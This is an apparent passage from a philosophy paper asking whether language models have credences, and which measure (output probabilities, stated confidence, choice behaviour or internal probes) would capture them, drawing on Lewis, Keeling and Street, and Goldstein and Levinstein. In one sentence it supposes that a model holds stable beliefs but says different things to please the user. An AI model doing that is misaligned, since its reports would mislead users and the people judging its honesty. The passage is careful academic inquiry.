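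The main objection is that the best measure may differ between models. A pretrained model's output probabilities can be well calibrated when it has not been trained to report its confidence. After post-training, its reported confidence may be the better measure.

One reply is to look for the reading that works best across many related models, and apply it even to a model whose behaviour fits it badly. Lewis (1983) similarly writes in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had posed his problem too individualistically, because Karl is a member of a kind, not a unique being. But it is unclear which models belong to the same kind, since post-training can make two versions of one network need different readings.

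A better reply is that the right measure can vary between models without being a matter of convention. If one model's choices follow its written probabilities and another's follow its token probabilities, those facts determine which measure is right for each model. This reply only helps when a model's choices clearly follow one measure more closely than the other, which was not the case in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

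### Can the purpose decide?

Perhaps the right measure depends on why someone wants to know. Someone predicting how often users will see "Canberra" needs the sampling frequency at the users' settings. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs a number that tracks accuracy, even if a tester has fitted it. Someone predicting whether an agent will check its work needs whatever best predicts that choice. "The model's confidence" would then be ambiguous in the way "the average income" is, since the mean and the median are both real quantities and neither is the true average.

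The view that the choice of measure is a convention describes much of current practice well. Keeling and Street note that methods for measuring confidence often come from engineering projects, such as attaching a reliability estimate to each answer. For that purpose, a calibrated number is useful whether or not it reflects any credence.

But we normally expect someone's credence to stay the same whatever an observer wants to use it for. The difficulty is clearest when researchers want to train models to report their own confidence faithfully, as Keeling and Street point out many do. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and writes that it is 95% confident. To say whether it is misreporting its confidence, we need to know what its confidence is. If its confidence depends on the observer's purpose, the same report can be honest for one observer and dishonest for another.

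A defender could answer that testing honesty is a purpose, and that it requires the number that guides the model's decisions. That would give the test a definite standard, but it would give up most of the view that the right number depends on the purpose. The number that guides decisions would be a better candidate for the credence than the others, which would be useful statistics about the model.

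### An indeterminate credence

If several measures are equally good, the model's credence may be indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thesis that there will always be rival interpretations of a speaker and no objective way to choose between them. Piers Rawling, writing about Davidson, applies the thesis to beliefs as well as meanings and compares it to the way data can fit more than one scientific theory. We usually think that one of those scientific theories could be true and the others false, but interpretationists deny that any further fact separates equally good interpretations.

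We could represent the model's credence by a range. Suppose the acceptable interpretations give the model credences from 0.55 to 0.75 that Canberra is the capital. On all of them, the model should buy a ticket that pays 1 if Canberra is the capital when the price is 0.50, and decline it when the price is 0.80. They differ on whether it should buy at 0.70. Each interpretation must be coherent as a whole, so one that gives 0.55 to the proposition gives 0.45 to its negation. We shouldn't combine the lowest credence in the proposition, 0.55, with the lowest in its negation, 0.25, because they come from different interpretations.

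Some philosophers also use ranges for people whose credence is imprecise because their evidence is too thin to support an exact one. If a range comes from rival interpretations of a model, each interpretation may attribute an exact credence to the model, but it is indeterminate which interpretation is correct. A measured range could come from an imprecise credence, rival interpretations or measurement error.

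We can leave out of the range any measures that fail as credences, such as the length-normalized score. If we included every candidate, the range might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would be too wide to mean much. We should also keep credences from before and after reasoning separate, since combining them would hide any change in the model's credence. The remaining interpretations may give different numbers, but the model may still be more confident of Canberra than of Sydney on all of them.

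Differences between wordings are harder to handle. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the possibility that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The answers of 0.75 and 0.55 to two wordings would then belong to two agents, each with a precise credence. But this makes coherence too easy, because the model could deny a statement in one conversation and its negation in another without any agent contradicting itself. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the reply that the model has stable beliefs but says different things to please the user. The model would then have a single credence, but its outputs would be a poor guide to it.

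### Is there a credence at all?

The most sceptical position is that the model has no credences, so none of the candidate numbers can be one. Keeling and Street don't go this far, but their three claims show that this is a serious possibility.

Keeling and Street first claim that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models. "The model is 75% confident" could instead be shorthand for a calibrated number that researchers have elicited. Keeling and Street reply that researchers distinguish a model that knows its own confidence from one that imitates a calibrated person. If the literal reading is right and models have no credences, such attributions of confidence are systematically false. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions to their claim, which could include engineers who only want to detect errors.

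They also think that researchers mean credences in a mentalist sense, as real states that help cause behaviour, rather than numbers derived from a pattern of choices. One reason they give is that researchers support their claims with reports and repeated answers, not consistent choices. This reason is weaker for newer work such as Smolin and Wilder's, which uses choices as evidence.

Their second claim is that it is plausible but unproven that models have such states. Some models can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the environment could explain this, but so could learned patterns in language that make the right text likely. Probes that predict whether a statement is true aren't proof either, because, as Keeling and Street point out, a probe could succeed even if the model had only desires, as long as their strength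 correlated with the truth.

Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measures may fail to track them. Whether a model has credences is therefore a separate question from whether those measures track them, and the sceptical position can confuse the two. A room would still have a temperature even if every thermometer in it were faulty. Likewise, disagreement between measures of a model's credence isn't enough to show that it has none.

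The best argument against the sceptic is that models' measured confidence predicts how they abstain, ask for help and make diagnoses. A graded state of confidence should produce this pattern, so the pattern is more specific evidence than the ability to describe a simulated room. The sceptic can answer that a model may work out a probability only when a prompt calls for one, and have no degree of belief beforehand. But if the model then acts on that probability, the probability functions partly as a credence. The sceptic has a stronger case against the idea that a model has one precise credence in every proposition before anyone asks.

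### Why a realist might look elsewhere

Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationism with representationalism, the view that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in the system. A representationalist can reject every candidate, because each is an output probability, a statistic of outputs or a written report, and these are at best effects of a credence.

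Suppose two models give the same probabilities to the same text in every conversation. One estimates how likely each claim is to be true and uses the estimate to choose its words, while the other looks up its responses in an enormous table. Every candidate number would be the same for both models, but a representationalist could say that only the first has credences. Lewis's approach also leaves room for a difference, because his data include what happens inside the subject. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question about language models easier to answer than interpretationists will, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals but limited evidence from their behaviour.

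Looking inside the network would still leave some choice of scale. A direction in the network's activity that separates true statements from false ones has no built-in scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can train a probe to turn it into a probability, but the result depends on the training statements, much as a fitted temperature depends on the tester's questions. Herrmann and Levinstein report evidence that this direction can differ even between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative sentences about cities. The same internal reading might then represent different degrees of confidence for each kind.

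A realist could try to set the scale by looking at how the model uses the internal state. Suppose researchers gradually strengthen the state while the model decides whether to pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia. The level at which the model starts to buy would correspond to a credence of 0.70, provided that it weighs gains and losses equally and has no general tendency to decline bets. If the model also started to buy at that level when 0.70 tickets were about other questions, and if every other price had its own level that held across questions, the scale would no longer depend on the researchers' choice of training statements.
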